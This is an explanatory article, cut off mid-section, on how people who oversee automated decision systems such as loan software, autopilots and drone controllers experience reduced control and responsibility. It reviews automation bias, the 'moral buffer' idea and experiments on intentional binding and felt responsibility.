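# Diminished moral agency and control in people who work alongside automated decision systems

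## What it means to lose moral agency and control at work

Many organisations place a person between an automated system and the final decision. For example, a bank employee approves or rejects loans that software has scored, and a physician acts on a computed estimate of whether treatment will help. Engineers call such a person a human in the loop, meaning that the person's approval, choice or supervision is a formal part of an otherwise automated decision process. Some of these people are overseers, who watch the system and step in when it goes wrong, usually by overriding it, which means rejecting or changing its output. People who work this way often report less control over the result and less responsibility for it, and many of them cannot in practice override an output they doubt. Philosophers and engineers have worried about this since at least the late 1970s.

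In an invented example, a bank's software recommends refusing a loan to an applicant who wants to expand her bakery, and the loan officer, with forty files to clear before lunch, clicks reject. The refusal is a mistake. The developers trained the software on years of past lending decisions, in which the bank's staff had turned down creditworthy people from the applicant's part of town. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), which also discusses loans, points out that bias in computer systems often comes from historical data on biased human decisions. The example raises the question of how responsible the officer is for the refusal.

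That question combines several others. Felt responsibility is how responsible the officer says he is; he might tell a colleague that the system turned the applicant down. Causal responsibility is how much his own input contributed to the refusal. If he clicks whatever the screen recommends, the applicant would have received the same letter without him, and he has contributed almost nothing. Moral responsibility is whether he deserves praise or blame. A small contribution does not automatically excuse him, since he may have had the time and authority to read the file and chosen not to. Finally, the applicant, his manager and a court may all blame him because his name is on the letter, even if there was nothing he could have done. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone.

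Suppose the officer says he does not feel responsible. He may be misjudging his part and need correcting. Or he may be right that he has little control. In that case, urging him to take ownership of his decisions would be asking him to believe something false, and the fault lies with whoever designed the job. His answer alone cannot show which is true, so someone has to find out what he could actually have done.

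Moral agency is the capacity to act on moral reasons and to be answerable for what one does. In the traditional philosophical view, as Brey (2014) describes it, moral agents know right from wrong, choose their actions freely based on what they have considered, and can be held morally responsible by others. Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, distinguishes the power to refrain from behaving inhumanely from the power to behave humanely on one's own initiative. A rigid approval process can limit both, since an officer may be unable to stop a bad refusal or to make an exception for someone who deserves one. He still has the capacity for moral agency, but he has less room to use it, or less confidence that he has any.

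The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. People can feel more or less control than they have. Experimenters often measure the sense of agency indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they were. A worker's weak sense of agency is evidence about their experience, but it doesn't establish how much they controlled or whether anyone should blame them.

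### Three ways of lacking control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions for moral responsibility that most philosophical accounts share: the person had some causal influence on the outcome, was able to know and consider what might follow, and was free to choose. Influence and freedom both concern control, so they can be combined into a single control condition, which requires that the person had suitable control over what happened. The knowledge requirement is called the epistemic condition, and it is met if the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what could follow. A loan officer who chose not to open a file therefore cannot use his ignorance of its contents as an excuse, because he should have known them.

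Workers most clearly lose control when automation leaves them with no power to change the output. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer systems in a number of countries largely carry out the decisions on student loans, social benefits, speeding tickets and tax returns, and the officials who meet citizens have little opportunity to question or alter the result. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that responsibility in such agencies had moved from "street-level" bureaucrats to "system-level" ones, the managers and computer experts who turn policy into algorithms and decision trees. These system-level staff therefore exercise the judgement, rather than the officials who deal with the public.

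A worker may instead have the power to depart from a system's output but lack the knowledge to judge it. Judges in several American states use risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions, and can depart from them. In 2016 a civil society organisation analysed the scores of 7,000 defendants and reported that they predicted poorly and appeared racially biased. The encyclopedia leaves open whether that analysis was right, but notes that the investigation also showed that the judges did not fully understand how the software calculated the probabilities, in part because the algorithm was proprietary. Too much information of the wrong kind can have the same effect. One operator of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, testified that she had become used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which did not concern patient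 safety. She tended to ignore them, and so failed to notice when the machine was about to overdose a patient.

Finally, a worker may be able to override a system and know enough to judge its advice, yet have no practical freedom to disagree. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, by Kari Gwen Coleman, describes K. Cass's 1996 analysis of expert systems, programs that give specialist advice. Cass held that when an employer's policy requires staff to follow the advice whatever they think of it, even an expert user no longer acts voluntarily and is therefore less responsible. An employer can impose such a policy without writing it down. If a loan officer must justify in writing every departure from the software's advice but never has to justify following it, he will learn that the bank wants him to agree.

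Shortage of time has much the same effect. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and they had too little training in a very complex system. They had formal control but too little knowledge and freedom to exercise it. The three deficits tend to occur together, so an employer who repairs one, for example by adding a veto button, may leave the worker no better off.

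People who could check an automated output may not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept the output without seeking or heeding evidence against it. Cummings uses the term only for over-reliance on automation, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses it for relying on automation too little. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Cummings summarises, people monitored gauges while carrying out a tracking task, with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong directives. Participants could have checked the directives against available evidence, but 39 out of 40 made errors by following the aid.

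Such deference can seem reasonable at the time, as it did when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The cruiser carried Aegis, a system for tracking and targeting aircraft, but its crew mistook the airliner for a military plane and killed all 290 people on board. Two other warships nearby had correctly identified it as civilian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither disputed the cruiser's identification because both captains thought the sophisticated Aegis system gave the *Vincennes* information they did not have. This bias is hard for people to notice in themselves because deferring to a better instrument is usually sensible.

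The difference between bias and powerlessness is important when asking whether people misjudge their part in a decision. A benefits official who cannot alter a decision describes her job accurately when she says "the computer decided." A participant in Skitka's experiment who said the same thing would be wrong, because the participant could have checked the contrary evidence. An interviewer who recorded only their words would attribute the same attitude to both.

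### Where the claim came from

According to Coleman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher James Moor argued in 1979 that people should establish what a computer is competent to decide, and why letting it decide serves their basic goals, before they hand the decision over. Otherwise, he warned, they would erode human responsibility and moral agency. Moor was writing about society's choices in general. In 1983 the engineer Thomas Sheridan, writing with Tibor Vamos and S. Aida, described a similar risk for individual operators. In a passage that Cummings quotes, they wrote that people using an automated system "may feel that the machine is in complete control" and so disclaim personal accountability for errors. They knew automated systems well, but this was a prediction, and it concerned only how responsible people feel.

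Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed the idea in a 1992 paper, *Human Agency and Responsible Computing*. Coleman's entry sets out their reasoning. They held that computers cannot be moral agents because they lack intentionality, the property mental states have of being about something. They relied on John Searle's Chinese room argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. Designers can still make a computer look like an agent. An interface that imitates a human partner encourages users to see the computer as an intermediary that could take the blame. The illusion is especially strong with closed-loop systems, which make decisions and act on them without human oversight, and with systems that have a reputation for expertise.

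As remedies, Friedman and Kahn propose that designers let users manipulate files and objects directly, so that they notice the computer less, and involve users in the design. They also favor open-loop systems, which recommend a course of action that the user may or may not follow. The loan officer already works with such a system. His software only recommends a decision, and he is formally free to click the other button. Open-loop systems therefore help only if the workload, the information on the screen and the manager's expectations leave users free to decline a recommendation in practice.

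Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, interviewed 29 male computer science undergraduates at a Californian university for an hour and a half each about whether computers are to blame for errors. The students judged two stories, one about a computer that gives a cancer patient too much radiation and one about a computer that wrongly rejects a qualified job seeker. Each story had a version with no human involved, one with a token human, such as a hospital orderly, running the system, and one with a qualified person, such as the attending physician, in charge. Most students (83%) thought that computers could make decisions or have intentions, and on average 21% consistently blamed the computer for the error. Involving a person, qualified or not, made no significant difference to how the students blamed the computer.

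Cummings later relied on this study, but it is weak evidence. The students were onlookers judging hypothetical errors, so the interviews covered how others assign blame, not what users feel. The students' reasons also suggest that they used "blame" to mean causal responsibility for the computer and moral responsibility for people. Of their justifications for blaming the computer, 96% referred to its place in the chain of events, while 80% of those for blaming people referred to falling short of a reasonable standard, as in negligence. Some students also noticed the problem of control. Of their reasons for excusing people, 41% concerned deference to an authority, perhaps from habit, lack of autonomy or the authority's greater power or knowledge.

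### The moral buffer

Cummings, then an assistant professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave this worry the name many engineers now use, the "moral buffer". A moral buffer is an interface or process that lets people distance themselves morally from the effects of their actions. She was thinking mainly of weapons. One of her examples is a military planning tool with a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, which she thought could further detach planners from the deaths they were planning.

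Cummings's medical example is closer to ordinary office work. Hospitals use a tool called APACHE to judge the stage of an illness at which further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended it for consultation only. Cummings fears that after years of good recommendations, overworked staff will rely on the tool more and more until its output becomes the default, and a doctor could then say that the computer made the decision to turn off life support. The system would have become closed-loop in effect without anyone changing how it works. She presents this as a possibility and cites no hospital where it happened.

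Psychology already had a term for this before the new one was introduced. Bandura's theory of moral disengagement explains how people with ordinary moral standards do harmful things without condemning themselves. Bandura argued that people normally keep to their standards because they anticipate self-reproach, but that they can switch this reproach off in several ways. They can redescribe the conduct through moral justification, euphemism or a flattering comparison. They can obscure their own agency by displacing responsibility onto an authority or diffusing it through a group or a division of labour. They can also disregard or distort the consequences, and dehumanise or blame the victims. Bandura considered technology too, writing that people do harm more easily when the suffering is out of sight and the act is remote from its effects, and he gave "faceless electronic warfare" as an example.

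Moral disengagement is something a person does, while a moral buffer is a thing or procedure in the person's surroundings. Cummings describes a moral buffer as an additional layer of ambiguity about responsibility, introduced by an artefact or process such as a computer interface or an automated recommendation, and says that moral buffers can be "the conduits for moral disengagement". Loan software could be a buffer even for a loan officer who never uses it as an excuse, and people disengaged morally long before there were computers. The distinction matters in practice because designers can change an interface but can't directly change a user's conscience.

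Bandura distinguishes a strong sense of duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions, and observes that the best functionaries have plenty of the first and feel none of the second. This observation fits the approving clerk better than anything in the weapons literature. An officer who clears his forty files promptly and accurately records every click may think of himself as highly responsible, but he might not feel accountable for how his decision affects the baker.

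Bandura's theory is hard to apply to automated work, though. Displacing responsibility means disowning a part one really played, and the theory was built for people such as soldiers and executioners, who clearly carried out the acts in question. Someone who cannot change a system's output has much less to disown, and calling her attitude "disengagement" assumes that she shares responsibility for the output, which is the point in dispute.

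Cummings supported her claim largely by analogy. She cited Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner who made mistakes. By her account, 70% refused to go on when the learner was in sight, but only 35% refused when the learner was somewhere remote. She also cited the military historian and psychologist Dave Grossman's claim that resistance to killing falls as range increases, so that significant numbers of people refuse to kill in hand-to-hand combat but virtually none refuse when firing from far away. She added research on social loafing, the tendency of people to take less responsibility for a task in a group than alone, and suggested that the computer becomes one more member of the group.

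These comparisons are reasons to take the hypothesis seriously, but neither isolates what happens when a person receives an automated recommendation and must accept or reject it. Milgram varied how close the volunteer was to the victim, and a human experimenter gave the orders. Grossman's bomber crews are far from their targets whether or not a computer advises them, while the loan officer may well be sitting across a desk from the applicant. Cummings herself wrote that the loss of moral responsibility among people working through computer interfaces was "not as clearly understood" as ordinary loafing, and called for more research.

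In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment closest to Cummings's subject. They required some participants in a simulated flight task to justify their strategies and outcomes. Those participants made fewer errors of automation bias and performed better overall, which is good evidence that making people accountable changes how they use automation. Cummings's claim is about the reverse influence, that automation weakens people's sense of accountability. None of the evidence she set out compares how responsible people feel with and without a decision aid.

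## The autopilot experiment: measuring the feeling of control

Six years after Cummings described the moral buffer, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and University College London, compared how much control the same people felt under different amounts of automation. In the experiment, reported in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, 13 people had to keep a simulated aircraft clear of other traffic. The researchers knew of no earlier study of the sense of agency in such an applied setting. They asked participants about causing an event, which is close to felt responsibility but leaves out praise and blame, so the experiment tests only part of Cummings's claim.

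### Handing over one step at a time

Participants watched their aircraft follow a flight path until another plane appeared in the way, ringed in red. In the most manual version, the participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirmed the command. After a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. The system detected the conflict in every version, and the researchers automated the remaining steps one at a time from one version to the next.

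| Level of automation | Who chooses the heading | Who sets it | Who engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | System | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | System | System | Person |
| Full automation | System | System | System |

Each person did nine trials at each level, with the levels in random order. After every trial they estimated, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds, how much time had passed between pressing the button and seeing the message. After each block of nine they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 (no causal involvement) to 3 (strong involvement). The participant's job at the third level is much like the loan officer's, because the system has prepared everything and the person only has to click.

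### Why the researchers asked about time

The experiment used time estimates to measure intentional binding. Asking people directly whether they did something has drawbacks. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency* points out that the question can seem bizarre when nobody else could have done it, and that people rarely make such judgements outside law courts. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) adds that participants who notice several conditions tend to rate each differently, even when they feel equally in control. With time estimates, few participants would know which answer makes them look more or less in control.

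In the original method, as Wen and colleagues describe it, a person watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds. Two blocks provide baselines. In one, the person presses a key whenever they like, nothing follows, and they report where the hand was when they pressed. In the other, they hear a tone they did not cause and report where the hand was when it sounded. In the remaining blocks, each press causes a tone 250 milliseconds later, and the person reports the time of either the press or the tone.

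People typically judge the press to be later, and the tone earlier, than in the baseline. As an invented example, suppose someone places the press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier. The binding is then 15 + 45 = 60 milliseconds, so that person experiences a 250-millisecond gap as 190 milliseconds. Patrick Haggard, a co-author of the autopilot study, first reported the effect with colleagues in 2002. They found that it disappeared, and even reversed, when the movement was involuntary, which is why many researchers came to treat it as a sign of agency.

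A quicker method, used in the autopilot study, is to ask participants to estimate the time between an action and its effect. Researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of stronger binding. This method suits complicated tasks in which participants could not also watch a clock, but it cannot show whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect has shifted.

### What happened as the automation increased

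The estimated intervals grew longer and the causal ratings fell with each step up in automation. Both effects were large compared with the unexplained variation (F = 26.2 for the intervals and F = 46.2 for the ratings, each with p below .01). Berberian and colleagues also correlated each person's interval estimates with their ratings across the four levels. The average correlation was -0.84, meaning that people tended to perceive a longer gap when they felt less involved. The team concluded that binding indirectly reflects how much agency people experience.

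The sample was small, and although the participants came from an aerospace laboratory, they had no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. Experienced pilots, who supervise autopilots as part of their job, might respond differently. Each person also contributed only four points to the correlation, and any two quantities that change steadily over four steps will correlate strongly, whether or not they have the same cause. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the two measures reflect the same experience, though it is good evidence that automation affected both.

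Automation had no significant effect on the estimates at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds. The authors suggest that binding occurs within a range of delays that differs from task to task. That may be right, but they offered it to explain this result and did not test it separately.

Full automation is also harder to compare with the other levels because participants had no button to press and instead judged the time from the green light and sound to the message. *Interplay of Agency and Ownership* (2014), which reports an experiment with an artificial hand, makes a similar comparison and notes that an interval between a press and a sound may seem different from an interval between two sounds for reasons unrelated to agency. This cannot explain the whole result, because participants pressed the same button at the other three levels and their estimates still lengthened from one level to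 the next.

The ratings are more useful for testing whether people misjudge their part in an outcome, and here participants seem to have judged it well. Someone who watched the system do everything and reported no causal involvement was correct. The authors acknowledge that the ratings "follow the facts of agency". A person who only pressed the button is a less obvious case, because the manoeuvre would not have happened without the press. But that person had chosen nothing about the manoeuvre, so a low rating was reasonable. The experiment therefore gives no sign that automation leads people to disown a part they played. To test for that, researchers would need to change how much control people feel without changing how much they have, or find cases where one rises as the other falls.

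### Help that makes people feel more in control

Some driving studies are among those cases, while others fit the original result. Wen and colleagues describe a simulator study in which the car corrected the steering only when it was leaving the road. On a questionnaire, drivers still reported significantly less agency than when they drove unaided, probably because they noticed the corrections. Binding is hard to use in driving because it needs a delay between a single action and its effect, while drivers steer continuously and expect the car to respond at once.

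In an earlier experiment by Wen and other colleagues, people moved a dot towards a target on a screen, and the computer ignored their mistaken commands. When the dot responded with a delay, which made the game very hard, people reported much more agency with this help than when the computer carried out every command. Another research group found the same with participants who knew about the help. The computer discarded some of the players' commands, so they had less control over the dot, but they felt more in control because it went where they wanted.

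People can also overestimate their control. Success seems to contribute a good deal to the feeling of control, and automated systems often succeed. A loan officer whose software usually recommends what he would have chosen may feel in charge of decisions he has no practical way to change, and may not realize this until he disagrees with one.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount of help in smaller steps. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while a computer took over part of the control. Their sense of agency rose with automation and began to fall only when automation exceeded 90%. In the autopilot study, it fell from the first step. One likely reason is that the joystick users kept steering at every level short of full automation, while the autopilot users lost a whole task at each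 step, beginning with the decision. If so, the sense of agency depends less on how much of the work a system does than on whether the person can still do something that affects the result as they intend.

### Unreliable assistants

Berberian later studied a system that made mistakes. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023), participants judged whether a cloud of moving dots was heading left or right and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. On some trials they chose the key freely, and on others they had to press the one the computer had selected. On half the trials the computer displayed a confidence level for its answer. The computer was less accurate than the participants in some blocks, about as accurate in others and more accurate in the rest. A sound followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay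 between the two. The analysis included 34 people, who each completed 432 trials over two sessions.

Binding was strongest with the least reliable system, where people underestimated the delay by an average of 159 milliseconds, compared with 127 for the most reliable. This difference appeared only when the computer displayed its confidence, with average underestimates of 184 and 121 milliseconds. The researchers explain that an unreliable assistant forces people to put more mental effort into staying in control, and that seeing its confidence helps them decide how much effort to make.

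On this explanation, binding reflects how hard people are working, which may have little to do with how much control they have. Another result is hard to reconcile with the authors' claim that the sense of agency "expresses causal responsibility". When the computer hid its confidence, binding was stronger on forced trials (156 milliseconds) than on free ones (121), even though a person who must press the arrow the computer chose contributes less to the choice than one who picks it freely. In the autopilot study, by contrast, binding weakened when the system took over the decision.

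Asking participants how much control they felt might have helped to interpret this, but the researchers chose not to because they feared the answers would influence participants' later ratings of how acceptable each system was. In those ratings, participants scored the most reliable system at 67 for usefulness and the least reliable at 45, so they preferred the system with which they showed the weakest binding.

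### A partner who might act

The strongest evidence that the two measures can move in opposite directions comes from an experiment in which participants answered both questions. In Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, people watched a circle grow on a screen and pressed the space bar to stop it. They lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if it turned red before they did. They sometimes worked alone and sometimes with "Bobby", a smiling avatar run by a simple program set to stop the circle on 30% of trials once it had passed 80% of its maximum size. Participants could press the space bar at any time in both conditions.

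A tone marked the moment the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour up to a second later. Participants held down the space bar for as long as they thought this gap had lasted, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. In the two main conditions, the researchers analysed only trials in which the participant, rather than Bobby, had stopped the circle. They also included a baseline in which people watched the circle stop by itself.

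In the first experiment, with 123 people, the average control rating fell from 68.7 when participants worked alone to 63.5 when they worked with Bobby. The reproduced interval fell from 98% of the true length to 91%, compared with 110% in the baseline. Participants reported less control but showed stronger binding. A second experiment with 102 people used slightly longer delays and found the same pattern, with ratings falling from 71.6 to 62.0 and reproduced intervals from 89% to 84%. The evidence for lower ratings is much better than the evidence for stronger binding. In the first experiment, the rating data were 7.5 times as probable if working with Bobby had an effect as if it had none. The same ratio for binding was only 2.3, which is inconclusive by the paper's own convention. Combining the two experiments raised the binding ratio to about 3.

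The second experiment also included a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act. Control ratings in this condition (69.7) were about the same as when people worked alone, and clearly higher than when Bobby could step in. People therefore report less control only when their partner is able to act. Le and colleagues draw the same conclusion about binding, but the evidence is weaker, because binding when Bobby only watched fell between the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from either.

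When participants stopped the circle themselves on trials with Bobby, they rated their control five to ten points lower out of 100 than when they worked alone. On some of those trials, Bobby would have stopped the circle if they had waited, so their key press made less difference and the lower rating could be a fair allowance for that. But the press still determined when the circle stopped and how many points they lost, so the drop could also be a small error. The experiment was not designed to separate these two explanations.

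The authors think that wondering what Bobby will do makes the decision harder, and that people remember the difficulty as a lack of control. They offer two explanations for the stronger binding. One is that people had an extra option, leaving the job to Bobby, and earlier studies had found more binding when people had more choice. The other is that people may track their own actions more closely when someone else could have produced the same result. The dot-cloud experiment does not fit the first explanation well. In that experiment, binding was no stronger with a free choice, and without the confidence display it was weaker.

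It is unclear whether ordinary office software would have the same effect as Bobby. The researchers told the journalist Eric Dolan (*The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, 2026) that Bobby would supposedly feel "sad" if nobody stopped the circle in time, and that they had not tested a human partner for comparison. Le and colleagues describe an earlier study by Francesca Ciardo and colleagues in which people reported less control when working with a robot but not with a mechanical pump. A thesis from the University of East Anglia, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, found lower ratings with any partner, including one described as a preprogrammed computer. These results conflict on whether people must see the machine as having intentions of its own in order to feel less control.

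### Telling a computer what to do

In the experiments described so far, the machine advised, assisted or competed with the person. Many people now instead give a computer an instruction and leave it to act. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online studies of this arrangement.

In the first experiment, 35 people pressed a key that caused a beep, then a synthetic voice announced a direction and a square moved that way. People underestimated the time between the key press and the beep, judged the time between the beep and the voice about correctly, and overestimated the time between the voice and the movement. It made no difference whether they chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar and let the computer choose at random.

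The second study, with 47 people, removed the beep and turned the task into a small game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. People underestimated the time between their key press and the computer's voice, but not the time between the voice and the ghost's movement. Again, choosing the direction had no effect on these estimates, but it had a large effect on how much people said they had caused the ghost to move. Those who had chosen the direction mostly said that they caused the movement, and those who had pressed the space bar mostly said that they did not.

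Both answers make sense. The player started the process by pressing the space bar, but the computer chose the direction, which determined whether the player gained or lost points. The direct question therefore detected a real difference in control that the time estimates missed. The authors conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility for their instructions should get them to reflect on what they are doing, because an instinctive feeling of agency may not extend to the final outcome.

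The evidence for that instinctive feeling is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The first gap began with the participant's own movement, while the second ran between two events that the participant only heard and saw. The fully automated autopilot condition has the same problem. The researchers also analysed the residuals, the errors that remained after a regression removed the influence of interval length. Residuals average zero across all the trials in a regression, so if those for one gap fall below zero, those for the others tend to fall above it. The researchers report a similar pattern in the raw errors. The result is sound as a comparison between the gaps, but it is weak evidence that there was no binding to the final outcome.

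### Does binding measure agency at all?

The indirect findings all assume that binding is related to agency. The main rival view is that people perceive any two events as closer together if they believe one caused the other. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post from the research group behind a prominent test of this idea, calls it causal binding. On this view, a voluntary key press followed by a tone is just one example of the effect, and the intention to press the key does not add to it.

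Keisuke Suzuki, Warrick Roseboom and colleagues ran that test in virtual reality, comparing otherwise closely matched situations with and without an intentional action. They found equally strong binding in both. Wiesing and Zimmermann repeated the study in *Intentional binding* (2024), and Le and colleagues cite their results as contrary to Suzuki's. Other work also questions how much binding depends on intention. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022), a review, argues that the older experiments comparing voluntary and involuntary movements had methodological flaws, and that any effect of intention on binding was rather small. A mathematical model in *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (2019) also treats the judgement of causation as central, and predicts binding even for an involuntary movement if the person perceives it as the cause.

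Defenders reply that binding can still reveal agency if the experiment controls for causation by comparing a voluntary action with a baseline that has the same causal structure. Researchers should then attribute only the extra binding to intention. Le and colleagues use binding on these terms while acknowledging the debate. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) agrees that a baseline is essential and says that an error in estimating an interval is not binding in itself. This counts against the dot-cloud study, where the researchers only subtracted the real delay from the perceived one. The paper also calls it a misinterpretation to say that binding measures the implicit sense of agency.

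The autopilot result still holds on the causal view, but it means something different. Participants might have perceived a weaker causal link between their button press and the outcome as the system took over more of the steps before it. That perception would be sensible, and it would also explain why the time estimates and ratings moved together, since both would reflect how much the participant's own input seemed to matter.

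### Why the two measures can disagree

Many researchers who find a split between binding and ratings explain it with a theory that Matthis Synofzik and colleagues proposed in 2008. They distinguished a feeling of agency, the background sense of being the author of an action, from a judgement of agency, which people form when they stop to think about who caused what. The feeling depends mainly on the movement and its immediate effects, while the judgement can depend on anything the person knows, including instructions, expectations and who else could have acted. If binding reflects the feeling and ratings the judgement, Bobby could lower one and raise the other without contradiction.

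Some independent evidence supports the idea that binding and people's explicit reports come from separate processes. In *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency*, binding grew stronger the more often people had just experienced an action producing its effect, but their stated predictions about the effect followed a different pattern. In *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019) had people control a virtual hand that first followed their movements either always or never, and then half the time. Removing a short break between the two phases reversed the first phase's effect on people's ratings but not on their binding. Ma and colleagues conclude that the two measures rely on different sources of information.

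The two-process theory can be too accommodating, however. If agreement between the measures is taken as evidence that binding tracks agency, and disagreement as evidence that it tracks a different layer of agency, no result would count against the theory. Sometimes there is no relationship to explain. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) found no significant relation between people's binding and their scores on an agency questionnaire, either in patients or in healthy participants. Binding is also noisy, as Wen and colleagues note, and researchers need many trials to detect it. The autopilot study collected only three estimates per person for each combination of delay and automation level.

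Ratings are more useful than binding for finding out whether people misjudge their part in an automated decision, despite the biases in self-report. Researchers can compare what people say they caused with what they did cause, whereas they can check an interval estimate only against the actual time. Neither method measures moral responsibility, and little was at stake when a circle turned red or a ghost lost points, unlike in later experiments that gave military cadets moral choices.

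## Three experiments on moral choices made with a machine

In the autopilot study, people judged how far they had caused a manoeuvre. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) addressed Cummings's worry more directly by asking the overseers of a delivery drone how responsible they were when it crashed. The researchers varied how many actions an overseer could choose from when the drone got into trouble.

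### Six buttons or one

The team recruited 280 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the answers of 274. Each person watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated drone that flew itself. In every video the drone met a critical situation, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that control was passing to the overseer. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The overseer had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

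A simulated AI greyed out the actions it had classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one selectable. Each person had the same number of options throughout. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always selectable. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. The researchers arranged this so that everyone would experience at least one bad outcome, including people who had been able to select only the correct action in the earlier videos.

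After the last video, participants rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One of them, "I was responsible for the crash of the drone," measured how responsible they felt. Other statements covered whether participants had caused the crash, could have prevented it, could have foreseen it and understood why it happened.

People who could select only one action felt much less responsible than everyone else, and thought they had contributed less to the crash and known less about it. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. The paper's test statistics imply that the number of options accounted for roughly 36% of the variation in the ranked answers on responsibility, 21% for causing the crash and 7% for knowledge.

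The AI made the drone safer only when it left the overseer one action. Over the first nine videos, people with one option chose correctly more often than the others, and faster. The only button they could press was always the right one, so their accuracy was due to the AI, and this arrangement made the least use of the overseer's judgement. People with two options did no better than people with six, which is surprising because even a guess between two should succeed more often. Faas and colleagues mention that the AI always removed the most unsuitable actions, so it may have removed ones that hardly anybody would have picked.

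Someone with one selectable action could still reject everything, but hardly anyone did. The paper reports 22 rejections in the group with one option, 11 with two, 6 with four and 11 with six. These total 50 out of 2,800 decisions, although the discussion gives 44. (The figure of 2,800 fits the 280 people recruited rather than the 274 analysed.) On either count, people rejected every action in less than 2% of decisions.

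Rejecting every action could not rescue the drone, so accepting one was sensible and not necessarily a sign of automation bias. Faas and colleagues think people avoided rejection because it was a "pseudo-choice". Many more people might have used a reject button that landed the drone safely. The experiment cannot show whether these overseers would have caught a bad recommendation if doing so had helped.

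The tenth video is the most useful for deciding whether people misjudge their part, because nobody in any group could have prevented that crash. Overseers with one option who rated their responsibility for it low were right, while those with more options who accepted responsibility were wrong, at least about that crash. The latter group had no way of knowing this, and because the right choice had saved the drone nine times, they could reasonably assume it would have done so again. Still, they claimed more control than they had, which is the opposite of the mistake that worried Cummings.

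Earlier crashes may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference. People with several options made more errors in the first nine videos, so many of them had probably already crashed the drone through their own choices. The statement they rated referred only to "the crash of the drone", so some may have been taking responsibility for an earlier one. Separate questions about each crash would have settled this.

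Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But in their last video, the two actions on offer would both have failed, and people with two options still felt about as responsible as people with six. A designer might therefore be able to keep overseers feeling responsible by leaving a second, useless button on the screen. In the loan office, this might be a choice between "refuse" and "refer to head office" when head office always refuses. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such pseudo-choices.

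The authors also infer that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, because participants held it and its developer about equally responsible. The answers are weak evidence for this, since the statement was only that "the system was responsible for the crash". People can agree with that in a purely causal sense, as they might agree that ice was responsible for a skid. The students whom Friedman and Millett interviewed in 1995 mostly blamed computers in this causal sense.

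The paper is inconsistent about whether the number of options affected how much responsibility people assigned to the AI. In the abstract the authors report no change, but their results include a small, significant difference between one option and six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups, so overseers with one option did not shift the responsibility they disclaimed onto the developer.

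### Advice before a strike

Most decision aids try to influence a person's choice without changing the options. A group led by Adriana Salatino at Belgium's Royal Military Academy has studied how such aids affect future officers. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the group's task, in which 31 cadets played drone operators on a simulated battlefield. The cadets were in their third or fourth year and knew the basics of the law of armed conflict.

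Each cadet looked at a grid of 2,500 cells representing a radar screen. One hundred grey cells each marked a group of ten allies, and in two-thirds of the trials a white cell marked an enemy. If the cadet held fire when an enemy was present, the enemy would kill five allies. If the cadet attacked, the enemy died, but allies fewer than five cells away were likely to be hit. The choice was easy when there was no enemy, or when no allies were close to it. In the hard trials, the cadet had to weigh five certain deaths against the risk of killing allies in the attack.

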